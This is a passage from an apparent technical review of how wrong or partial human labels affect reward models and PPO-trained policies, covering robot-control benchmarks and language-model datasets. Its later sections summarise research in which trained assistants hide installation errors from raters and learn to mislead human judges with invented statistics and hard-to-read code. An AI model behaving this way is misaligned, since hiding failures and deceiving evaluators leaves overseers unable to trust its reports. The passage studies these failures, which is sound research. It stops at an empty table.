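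$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right)\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2, this comes to 1.71, so the filter should suspect any choice to which the model gives a probability below 18%.

In practice, RIME sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the labels it kept unchanged in the last update. It then adds a safety margin, because the robot's behavior keeps changing and a correct label on an unfamiliar clip can also have a high loss. The margin narrows over time. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below the resulting threshold. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability below 0.001, RIME reverses the label and trains on the result. It leaves out the remaining labels.

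A filter like this needs a reasonable reward model to start with, or it will throw out good labels and the model will learn from what remains. RIME therefore trains the reward model before any labels arrive, to predict the bonus that the robot earns for exploring.

With 30% of labels wrong, RIME's return on Walker was 741 and PEBBLE's was 431. Removing either RIME's early training (457) or its threshold for discarding labels (492) eliminated most of the gain. Removing label reversal had less effect, lowering the return to 693. Across five error rates up to 30%, RIME clearly beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks. The two were about level, at 602 and 605, on the sixth task, which requires a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah to run.

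The same experiments allow a rough check on the rule that a label from a source with flip rate $e$ is worth about $(1-2e)^2$ clean ones. Cheng and colleagues varied both the flip rate and the number of labels, so one can compare RIME's returns on Walker with the number of clean labels to which each set should be equivalent:

| Labels | Share wrong | Equivalent clean labels | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
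| 1,000 | 20% | 360 | 894 |
| 500 | 10% | 320 | 909 |
| 500 | 20% | 180 | 806 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 160 | 741 |
| 500 | 30% | 80 | 493 |

The returns follow the third column closely, and the results for Quadruped and the button task follow the same pattern. The rule ignores RIME's filtering, so the fit may be partly luck, but it is still some of the best evidence from control tasks that random errors have mostly the same effect as having fewer labels.

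Wrong labels do more harm to algorithms that rely more heavily on each label, which helps to explain why studies disagree about how harmful a 10% error rate is. With 10,000 labels, PEBBLE still pressed the button 93% of the time when 10% were wrong. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a related algorithm called MRN succeeded only 16% of the time on the same task at the same error rate, and 2.3% of the time when 15% of labels were wrong. MRN's designers intended it to need few labels, and in another test on this task Cao and colleagues gave it just 100. When the researchers added a rough handwritten reward, based on the distances between the arm, the button and the target, success at a 10% error rate rose from 16% to 99%.

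### Errors that follow a pattern

RIME's filter flags labels that contradict a confident prediction. Random flips produce many such labels, but a person's mistakes may not. Li and colleagues tested RIME with errors that depend on what the clips show, at rates from 10% to 40%. Depending on the run, the wrong labels fell on pairs of clips that looked alike, pairs that differed greatly in how much force the robot used, or pairs that the reward model scored nearly equally. Other runs combined these error types.

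The table shows average returns over five runs on the HalfCheetah running task, for RIME and for PEBBLE, which has no filter:

| Where the errors fall | Algorithm | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | RIME | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| At random | PEBBLE | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| Similar clips | RIME | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Similar clips | PEBBLE | 435 | 539 | 399 | 231 |
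| Nearly equal scores | RIME | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Nearly equal scores | PEBBLE | 673 | 488 | 322 | 188 |
| Similar clips and nearly equal scores | RIME | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Similar clips and nearly equal scores | PEBBLE | 672 | 634 | 514 | 280 |

In the last two rows, the kind of error that reduced RIME's return to zero hurt PEBBLE less than random flips did. RIME's filter probably caused the collapse. When the reward model gives two clips equal scores, either label has a loss of 0.69, so the filter can't detect a wrong one and RIME trains on it. Once the model has learned the wrong order, correct labels on similar pairs start to have a high loss, and the filter may discard or even reverse them.

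The Stochastic teacher is right at least half the time, even on the closest pairs. In the test with errors on nearly equal scores, the experimenters give every pair they select a wrong label, which breaks the condition that errors must stay below one half for each type of pair. These pairs are close only in the reward model's estimate, and early in training they can include pairs that any person would find easy. A human rater can't see the model's scores, so this is more of a stress test than a realistic imitation of human error.

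Across the three walking and running tasks, patterned errors lowered RIME's return more than random flips did in 83% of comparisons at a 10% error rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. RIME often coped better with errors on clips with large differences in force than with random flips. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter can learn to recognize these errors because they share an obvious feature.

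Li and colleagues also conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. At least one of the three unfiltered algorithms they tested, PEBBLE and two others, did better than RIME in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any one of four equally good algorithms would fail to come first 75% of the time. Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher return in only 10 of 28 patterned settings on HalfCheetah, but in 20 of 28 on Walker and 24 of 28 on Quadruped. A filter designed for random flips therefore often still helps, but it can also fail completely.

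When errors fell on pairs of similar clips, giving less weight to the labels on such pairs improved RIME's results on Walker. But this simple remedy requires someone to find out first what kind of mistake the raters make.

### How often people contradict the task reward

Simulated teachers usually mislabel 10% to 40% of pairs. The few error rates measured for real people in control tasks are at the top of that range or above it.

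Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge clips of a one-legged robot that was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned from 100 of these labels to do several backflips in a row, and did much better than PEBBLE.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, checked two public datasets in which people had compared clips of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the task reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, while random labels would have contradicted it about 50% of the time. If the task reward is the right standard, more data from these raters would not help, because a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would rank most pairs of clips the wrong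 way round.

But the task reward may not be the right standard. A programmer wrote its formula, and the raters may have cared about something else, such as how smoothly the hand moved. A high rate of contradiction between the raters' labels and the formula doesn't show which better describes good performance.

Agents trained on these labels still did well by the task reward. On a scale where 100 is usually expert performance, Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on one dataset and 89 on the other. This is probably because the agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded attempts, and an agent that mostly imitates good attempts can succeed even with a poor reward function.

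Rajaram and colleagues flipped labels in human preference data for a simulated walking robot, then trained agents offline on recordings that included expert performances. As the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 20%, the correlation between a standard model's learned reward and the true reward fell from 0.50 to 0.11, but the agent's score stayed at about 109. At 40%, the correlation was slightly negative and the agent still scored 94. Good performance after offline training is therefore poor evidence that the reward model is robust to wrong labels.

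### From SAC to PPO

PrefPPO is the only agent trained by PPO in these experiments with wrong labels. RIME, MRN and the other algorithms that Li and colleagues tested all use SAC, and Rajaram and colleagues used an offline algorithm. Yang and colleagues ran PrefPPO in 2026 as a baseline for a new method, but they mention no deliberate label errors. PrefPPO averaged 284 on four Quadruped tasks, and the new method averaged 665. PrefPPO can evidently struggle on a hard task even without deliberate label errors, so a low return with an error-prone teacher isn't necessarily due to the teacher's errors.

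Reported ties and unmarked labelling errors should also affect PPO agents differently, because the difference arises in the reward model, which learns from comparisons in the same way whichever algorithm trains the policy. Lee and colleagues saw the same broad pattern with both algorithms.

The amount of damage may be different with PPO. PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all of the robot's stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so a few bad labels can affect everything it learns from. PPO learns only from recent behavior, and Lee and colleagues describe it as more robust to rewards that change during training. However, PPO needs more practice to learn the same task, and throughout that practice it is trained toward whatever behavior the reward model currently scores highly.

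RIME's filter changes only how the reward model learns, so an engineer could use it with PPO. Its early training phase may not carry over as well, because Cheng and colleagues designed it partly to fix a problem in PEBBLE, which, after the exploration phase, resets the network that estimates future rewards. Only a test could show how much of RIME's advantage would remain with PPO.

These robots also start with no useful skills, and nothing in their training keeps them close to behavior that already works. A robot with a bad reward model may never learn to stand up. A chatbot can already write fluent text when PPO begins, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from there, so the same share of wrong labels could do much less harm.

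## Tests with wrong labels in language models

Wrong labels harm a chatbot only if they distort the reward model's scores and the distorted scores change what the policy writes. Many experiments test the reward model but not the policy trained with it.

### How many labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding suspect labels, to check five public datasets. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot responses.

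| Dataset | Who labeled it | Kind of label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | Severity of harm, 0 to 3 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | Overall score, 1 to 10 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | Which of two responses won | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | Which of two responses won | 47.8% |

Cleanlab needs a classifier that predicts each example's label without having trained on that example. It uses the classifier's average confidence in a label as the threshold for flagging errors. For example, if the classifier gives responses labeled good a 65% chance of being good on average, Cleanlab flags any response labeled bad that gets at least a 65% chance of being good.

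Cleanlab flags a label that doesn't fit the pattern of the others, which can happen even when the rater made no mistake. It processed 321,600 items, about twice the roughly 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, so it apparently treated each response separately, as good if it had won its comparison and bad if it had lost. A good response that lost to a better one would then be labeled "bad".

Even perfect raters would produce many labels like that. If the two responses in a pair are of independent quality, responses from the better half of the dataset still lose a quarter of their comparisons. Cleanlab would flag about 11% of these perfect labels if its classifier predicted the quality of every response exactly. It would flag about half if the classifier had learned nothing, because the predictions would fall above or below their average at random. The figures for HH-RLHF and SHP, the only two of the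 five datasets that record choices instead of ratings, lie between these extremes. Much of the contrast in the table could therefore come from the format of the data.

Cleanlab can also miss real problems. If raters consistently prefer long answers, it will flag few of their labels because those labels follow a pattern.

An older estimate uses whole comparisons, which is closer to what the raters judged. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. They defined a comparison's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about 25% of the comparisons, even though the models had trained on those labels.

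Some of these labels are plainly wrong. In one comparison, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. One response was "That's a tough one" and the other was a paragraph of sensible advice. The label favored the first, with a preference strength of −5.86. In another, a user wanted help planning a running routine, and both responses asked what kind of routine they had in mind. The preference strength was very close to zero. It was 9.16 for a comparison between refusing to give out a singer's home address and supplying one.

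GPT-4's judgments largely supported this measure. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 validation comparisons with the highest preference strength, 54% of those near zero and 16% of those with the lowest. GPT-4 may share some biases with the reward models, so its disagreement with the human labels is not independent proof that they are wrong.

Many of the doubtful labels are close calls. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF comparisons 12 times each. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of the comparisons in the fifth with the smallest gaps between reward-model scores, and on more than half in the fifth with the largest gaps. The true error rate of HH-RLHF remains unknown, partly because many pairs may have no right answer.

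### What random labels do to a reward model

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, damaged labels on purpose. They used HelpSteer2, in which raters compare two responses on a seven-level scale from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). They replaced some of the labels with random draws from the seven levels, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result, and measured its accuracy on two standard tests:

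| Labels randomized | Labels favoring the wrong response | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The second column follows from how they drew the labels, assuming that the original labels were right and none were ties. A random label has a 3/7 chance of favoring the right response, a 3/7 chance of favoring the wrong one, and a 1/7 chance of favoring neither. Randomizing a label is therefore milder than flipping it. Randomizing 25% of the labels reduces the right response's lead by a quarter, the same reduction as flipping 12.5% of them.

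Randomizing every label destroys all the information, as does flipping half of them. Flipping every label preserves the information in reverse, and an engineer could recover it by changing the sign of the scores.

Randomizing three quarters of HelpSteer2's 8,677 training comparisons should leave the equivalent of about 540 clean ones, if the value of a label falls with the square of the remaining lead of correct labels over wrong ones. The reward model trained on them still scored 0.722 on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 0.5. It started as a language model that could already follow instructions, so it may have needed only a few hundred good labels to learn which of the qualities it already recognized mattered to the raters.

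Afsharrad and colleagues' claim that performance with 25% of labels randomized matches the clean baseline holds on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench, where accuracy fell by four points. Small differences between runs mean little, however, since the model trained entirely on random labels scored higher on RewardBench's reasoning questions (0.668) than the model with half its labels randomized (0.619).

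Errors about how much better one response is than another did almost no damage. In another set of runs, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench score was 0.846.

Afsharrad and colleagues used a loss that learns where raters draw the lines between levels, so the exact figures may not apply to an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. But the slow decline fits what Shen and colleagues found with flipped labels in ordinary reward models. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of their reward models.

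### What correcting the labels does to a PPO policy

To find out which labels harm training, Wang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF by preference strength, split it into ten equal groups, and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Models trained on the other six learned useful preferences, but the strongest group did not produce the best model, because that model quickly fitted its labels by learning superficial patterns.

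When the researchers reversed the labels in the bottom two groups, those groups became about as useful as normal data, which suggests that many of the original labels were the wrong way round. Label smoothing had barely helped in the tests on simulated robots, but it helped here when the researchers applied it only to the suspect labels.

These experiments with separate groups tested only the reward model. In their PPO experiments, Wang and colleagues compared reward models trained on the full dataset with and without corrections, and removed the KL penalty to make differences easier to see. The policy's divergence from its starting point rose steadily with the corrected reward models, but abruptly and erratically late in training with the uncorrected one.

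The peer-reviewed version of this work, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), reports how good the resulting policies were. GPT-4-turbo compared their responses with those of a policy trained by ordinary RLHF, on 100 prompts for each test. The policies started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The figures are wins, ties and losses against ordinary RLHF:

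| Change to reward-model training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the most suspect labels | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 |
| Add a margin that grows with preference strength | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 |
| Replace labels with graded ones | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 |

Applying the logistic function to the preference strength gives the graded labels. The bad answer about studying goes from a certain win to a 0.3% chance of winning, the two questions about running become a tie, and the refusal to share the address still has a 99.99% chance of winning. The rule reverses likely mistakes and restores ties where the rating procedure had forced a choice.

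Correcting labels made the policy much less harmful but no more helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels concern harmful prompts, and that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. On summaries, where they expected fewer wrong labels, reversing suspect labels gave a lead of 53 to 42, which could easily be chance. So the effect of label errors on a PPO policy can be large or negligible depending on the task, even with the same base model and training method.

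On MT-bench, a general conversation test, reversing labels raised the score from 5.82 to 6.22. Part of this improvement may come from an AI judge scoring longer answers higher, since on another benchmark the reversed-label policy's responses averaged about 8% longer than the ordinary policy's. The harmlessness result is harder to explain by length. These runs had no KL penalty, so wrong labels might do less damage in ordinary PPO training.

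### Leaving out the close calls

Lin and colleagues tested a different remedy with PPO. They trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF, measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each comparison, and kept only the comparisons with the largest gaps. They ignored which response the label favored, so clear labeling errors, where the model scored the rejected response much higher, would stay in the data.

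They then trained a new reward model and a new PPO policy. GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with the ones that human raters had chosen in the dataset:

| Starting model | Win rate, all comparisons | Win rate, random subset | Win rate, largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Each subset figure is the best result from several subset sizes, which inflates the results for both kinds of subset. The filtered data still clearly performed best, with only 40 to 60% of the comparisons. Results generally got worse when Lin and colleagues kept a smaller share, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified version of what people prefer.

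The reward models trained on filtered data had about the same accuracy on new comparisons, the usual measure of reward-model quality, as those trained on random subsets. But the policies trained with the filtered-data models were much better.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the policy

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. It counts every comparison equally, whatever the gap between the two scores. In PPO, the size of the gaps affects training, and some comparisons matter more than others.

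Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with true qualities of 0, 1 and 2, and the starting model writes each of them equally often. The average quality is then 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, three reward models would lead to these optimal policies:

| Scores for the poor, fair and good response | Accuracy | Average quality of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 100% | 1.26 |
| 1, 0, 4 | 67% | 1.99 |
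| 0, 4, 3 | 67% | 1.12 |

The first reward model ranks every pair correctly, but its scores are so close together that the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Multiplying the scores by ten would raise the average quality to 1.98. The second misranks the two worse responses, but this hardly matters because the policy almost never writes either of them. The third is as accurate as the second, but its mistake is among the highest-scoring responses, which the policy learns to write. Multiplying its scores by ten would lower the average quality to 1.00, because the policy would write almost only the fair response.

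This could explain part of Lin and colleagues' result. Their filtered reward models were more confident about which response would win, meaning the gaps between scores were wider, but accuracy stayed about the same. If the PPO code did not rescale the scores, wider gaps would have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. A fair comparison would tune the penalty separately for each reward model.

Large mistakes also matter more to PPO than small ones. On RewardBench, Afsharrad and colleagues found that a Bradley-Terry model trained only on which response won made 433 errors, while one that also learned from the strength of preferences made 282. The first model's errors averaged 3.8 points and reached about 20, while the second's averaged 0.5 and reached about 2.5. The two models may use different scales, so the true difference in severity is probably smaller than it appears. But accuracy doesn't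 measure severity at all, because it counts a bad response scored 20 points too high as a single error, the same as a near-tie ranked the wrong way round.

Accuracy on existing responses also says little about the unfamiliar text that a policy may write later in PPO training.

Pan and colleagues' 2026 experiments show how much of a reward model's improvement can fail to carry over to the policy. Their method compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar responses and leaves out the labels that fit worst, up to the share that Cleanlab estimates to be wrong. With 20% of the labels flipped in PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model's scores explained 77% of the variation in the clean labels, compared with 64% for standard training.

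The researchers then trained policies with GRPO, not PPO, and had another AI model judge how safely the policies responded to attempts to provoke harmful answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one benchmark, 0.658 to 0.684 on a second, and 0.217 to 0.268 on a third. These gains are modest, but training lasted only 20 steps, partly to avoid overoptimization. A longer run would give the policy more opportunity to exploit the noisier reward model's errors.

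### Flips that depend on the responses

Raters probably make more mistakes on some kinds of comparison than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (December 2025) simulated errors that depended on features such as response length. It used a noise model to give each pair of responses a probability that its label would be flipped, then reversed every label whose probability exceeded 80%. It adjusted the noise model so that between 10% and 40% of all labels were wrong.

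These experiments used DPO, so they involved neither PPO nor a separate reward model. Accuracy here is how often the policy's implied scores rank a clean pair correctly, and the win rate is against the policy's own starting model. The results for standard DPO on a 1-billion-parameter model were:

| Labels flipped | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate |
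|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

HH_Golden is a variant of HH-RLHF in which the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. When 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the labels were still correct, accuracy on it stayed close to that percentage. This would be expected if the model had learned the wrong labels as thoroughly as the correct ones. The model could learn to rank the mislabeled pairs backwards because they were of recognizable kinds.

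Im and Li proved that, given enough samples, random label flips in well-separated data should leave accuracy nearly intact. HH_Golden is about as well separated as preference data gets, yet flips that followed a pattern still ruined the result. Those flips made almost all the labels wrong for some kinds of pairs, whereas random flips leave most labels correct for every kind of pair.

The table also shows that accuracy and policy quality can each fall without the other. With 10% of labels flipped, the HH_Golden policy still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly, but its responses lost to those of its starting model about two times in three. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell almost to chance, while the win rate ended close to its starting value. This may be because the flips rewarded a style, such as longer answers, that the AI judge happened to favor.

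While training the policy, the proposed remedy, FA-DPO, also estimates the chance that each pair's label was flipped. If the estimate is above one half, training can push the policy toward the response labeled as rejected. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 98.8% accuracy and a 78.6% win rate on HH_Golden. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback with the same share of flips had a win rate of 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with standard DPO.

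This test gave FA-DPO some advantage, because the method estimated the flips from response length, one of the features that had determined them. Real raters' mistakes might depend on something nobody has thought to measure, such as whether a false claim sounds authoritative. The same correction would work in the loss for a separate reward model, which could then supply scores to PPO, but the reported experiments cover only DPO.

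### When the reward itself is wrong

Wrong labels affect PPO only through the reward model. An experiment could isolate the effect of errors on PPO itself by skipping the reward model and corrupting the reward directly. Mathematics problems suit this because a program can check the answers.

Suppose the program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but swaps the two scores at random 40% of the time. Correct answers then earn 0.6 points on average and wrong ones 0.4, so the policy still scores highest by solving the problem. By the same rule as for flipped labels, PPO would need roughly 25 times as many attempts to detect the difference, but the extra attempts take only computing time.

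Suppose instead that the program grades every answer correctly, except that it accepts blank ones. The policy solves 30% of the problems and at first leaves one answer in a thousand blank, so the program is right on 99.9% of the policy's early outputs, far more often than the first program. But a policy that left every answer blank would get 1 point per problem, compared with about 0.3 for one that kept trying to solve them. Once a few blank answers appeared in training, PPO would reinforce them. More training would then make the policy worse at mathematics, whereas it would reduce the effect of random errors.

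Experiments with the same share of wrong rewards could reach opposite conclusions about how much error PPO tolerates, depending on whether the program that checks answers makes a fresh random error at each attempt or the same error every time, and on whether it rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. If it randomly rejected 40% of correct answers but never accepted a wrong one, solving the problem would still be the only way to earn a reward.

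Random errors do harm even when there is no correct signal for them to obscure. When Yan and colleagues replaced their reward models' scores with random numbers, PPO produced a worse policy than it did with a constant reward of zero. Random rewards don't push the policy in any particular direction, but each update still changes it.

Rater errors start out random, like those of the first program, but can end up fixed, like those of the second. A contractor may hit the wrong key at random, but once the reward model has trained on that label, its effect is fixed in the network's weights. The reward model will then give the same response the same score however many times PPO tries it. More labels or an ensemble of reward models can reduce these errors before or during PPO, but more PPO training on the same reward model can only exploit them further.

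## When raters see only part of what happened or never meant to give feedback

Random errors average out over enough labels. But if raters can't see something that matters, they all tend to make the same mistake, and more labels only reinforce that mistake in the reward model.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works through a case in which people judge an AI assistant by its log file. The assistant's task is to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. After installing the driver, it can stop, try to install CUDA normally so that any error appears in the log, or try to install it with a command that suppresses error messages. In one version, the driver earns 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides the failure.

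A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a total of −5. Raters who find both explanations equally likely value this log at −2 and a log with a visible error at −4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who saw everything would choose the hidden failure over the visible one 27% of the time. Raters who see only the logs choose it 88% of the time. Correcting for random flips won't help, because most of the labels are wrong.

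### Hidden failures and wasted effort

Suppose half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed. The three policies then have these average values:

| After installing the driver | True value | Value as raters see it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF learns the right-hand column, so the policy with the highest learned reward is the one that suppresses errors.

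In general, let $s$ be everything that happened, $o$ what the rater observed, and $G(s)$ the true total reward. The rater has a belief $B(s\mid o)$ about what happened and chooses by the average reward under that belief:

$$\hat G(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s),\qquad P(o\succ o')=\sigma\big(\hat G(o)-\hat G(o')\big)$$

Write $J$ for a policy's average true reward and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average reward as raters see it. Raters overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others. If $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate, then

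$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^+-E^-$$

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better to raters and $E^+$ is higher. In overjustification, $E^-$ is lower but the policy is worse, because it gives up something of value to make a good impression. They compare this to a doctoral student who uses the whole weekly meeting to go over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

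They prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, any policy that RLHF wrongly prefers to the best one shows at least one of these faults. Such a policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the best policy, so by the equation it must have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both.

A policy that suppresses errors shows deceptive inflation, and raters overestimate its value by 1.5 points on average. For overjustification, suppose that CUDA installs only 10% of the time and that raters who see a log with only the driver are 90% sure the assistant has hidden a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but raters value its log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA without hiding errors averages −2.5, so RLHF prefers that policy because raters can see that nothing was hidden, even though the installation usually fails.

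Suspicious raters are therefore only a partial solution. In the first version of the task, hiding errors is no longer advantageous once raters are more than five-sixths sure that a log with only the driver means a hidden failure. But raters this suspicious also penalize an assistant that honestly stopped. Ideal raters who knew exactly how often the policy hides errors would judge it correctly on average. But PPO keeps changing the policy, so a belief that was accurate at the start of training may be wrong later.

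An ensemble of reward models would not catch the problem either, because every member would learn from the same misleading labels.

### What a learner can recover if it knows what raters saw

Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything. Lang and colleagues also tried a learner that knows $B$ and looks for a true reward that would explain the raters' choices. They tested both methods on CUDA and on a second task, installing Python and then NumPy, a Python library. By default, the log doesn't record a successful NumPy installation. A verbose setting records it, but the person dislikes the long log. Below, "suspicion" is the probability that raters give to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention the second package, and "trust" is the probability they give to a quiet success in the same case.

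| Task and chance of success | Raters' belief | Standard RLHF | Informed learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% suspicion | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Install openly |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% suspicion | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% trust | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% trust | Install with long log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

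The standard method failed in all four cases, and the informed learner found the best policy in three. The experiments used toy problems, simulated raters and an exact planning method instead of PPO.

The informed learner failed in the first case because the feedback doesn't determine the reward. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from raters' choices. If raters think both kinds are equally likely, values of 10 and 10 lead to the same choices as −90 for a success without suppression and 110 for one with it. A policy trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors every time.

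Lang and colleagues call these reward functions feedback-compatible. They differ from the true one only by a constant and by amounts that average to zero, under the raters' belief, for every possible observation. Even unlimited data can't narrow the set further. In the NumPy task the set contains only the true function, because the value of Python alone can be learned from other logs, and the value of a quiet NumPy installation then follows by subtraction. In the second CUDA case the ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result to luck.

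$B$ is hard to know in practice, since beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. Small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the learned reward if there is no ambiguity. When there is, some reward functions compatible with the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. A learner that kept track of all the compatible reward functions could avoid actions that are bad under some of them, but Lang and colleagues leave this to future work. They also suggest mixing cheap partial judgments with expensive complete ones, or letting raters question the policy about what they can't see, though that would require a way to get reliable answers.

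### When PPO makes wrong answers more convincing

People can also miss things in plain view because checking would take too long. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what PPO does in that situation, with human judges, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one policy on a task-specific reward model, fitted to the judgments of people who had evaluated such arguments without a time limit. They trained another on a general reward model, fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies.

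In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs for difficult problems. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This rule imitated how people in a pilot study had checked each program, using an average of 2.4 simple tests. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

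After PPO, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The time limits applied only to this final evaluation.

| Reward used in PPO | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, task-specific model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
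| Answers, general model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were correct hardly more often than before. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. Readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the judges weren't putting in less effort.

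The trained policies argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with selective quotations or invented statistics. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on their own tests. One such program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it usually failed the first test a judge tried.

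When Wen and colleagues ran PPO with actual correctness as the reward, outputs became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. The damage therefore probably came from the gap between the reward and the truth, not from PPO itself. The judges were also much like the developers who would have to notice the problem, and a spot check by such people would have suggested that the model was improving.

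### Asking for feedback after the consequences

A person who has just received advice about a purchase doesn't yet know whether it was good. If a chatbot wrongly says that a television has the right screen, the customer may leave happy and discover the mistake at home.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback after a simulation of what happens next. In the main experiment, a chatbot had access to the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer, chose what to buy and supplied the preferences for training. It gave immediate feedback based only on the conversation, and hindsight feedback after also receiving some information about the outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement.

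True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase missed the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Satisfaction also ran from −1 to 1. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters after PPO:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
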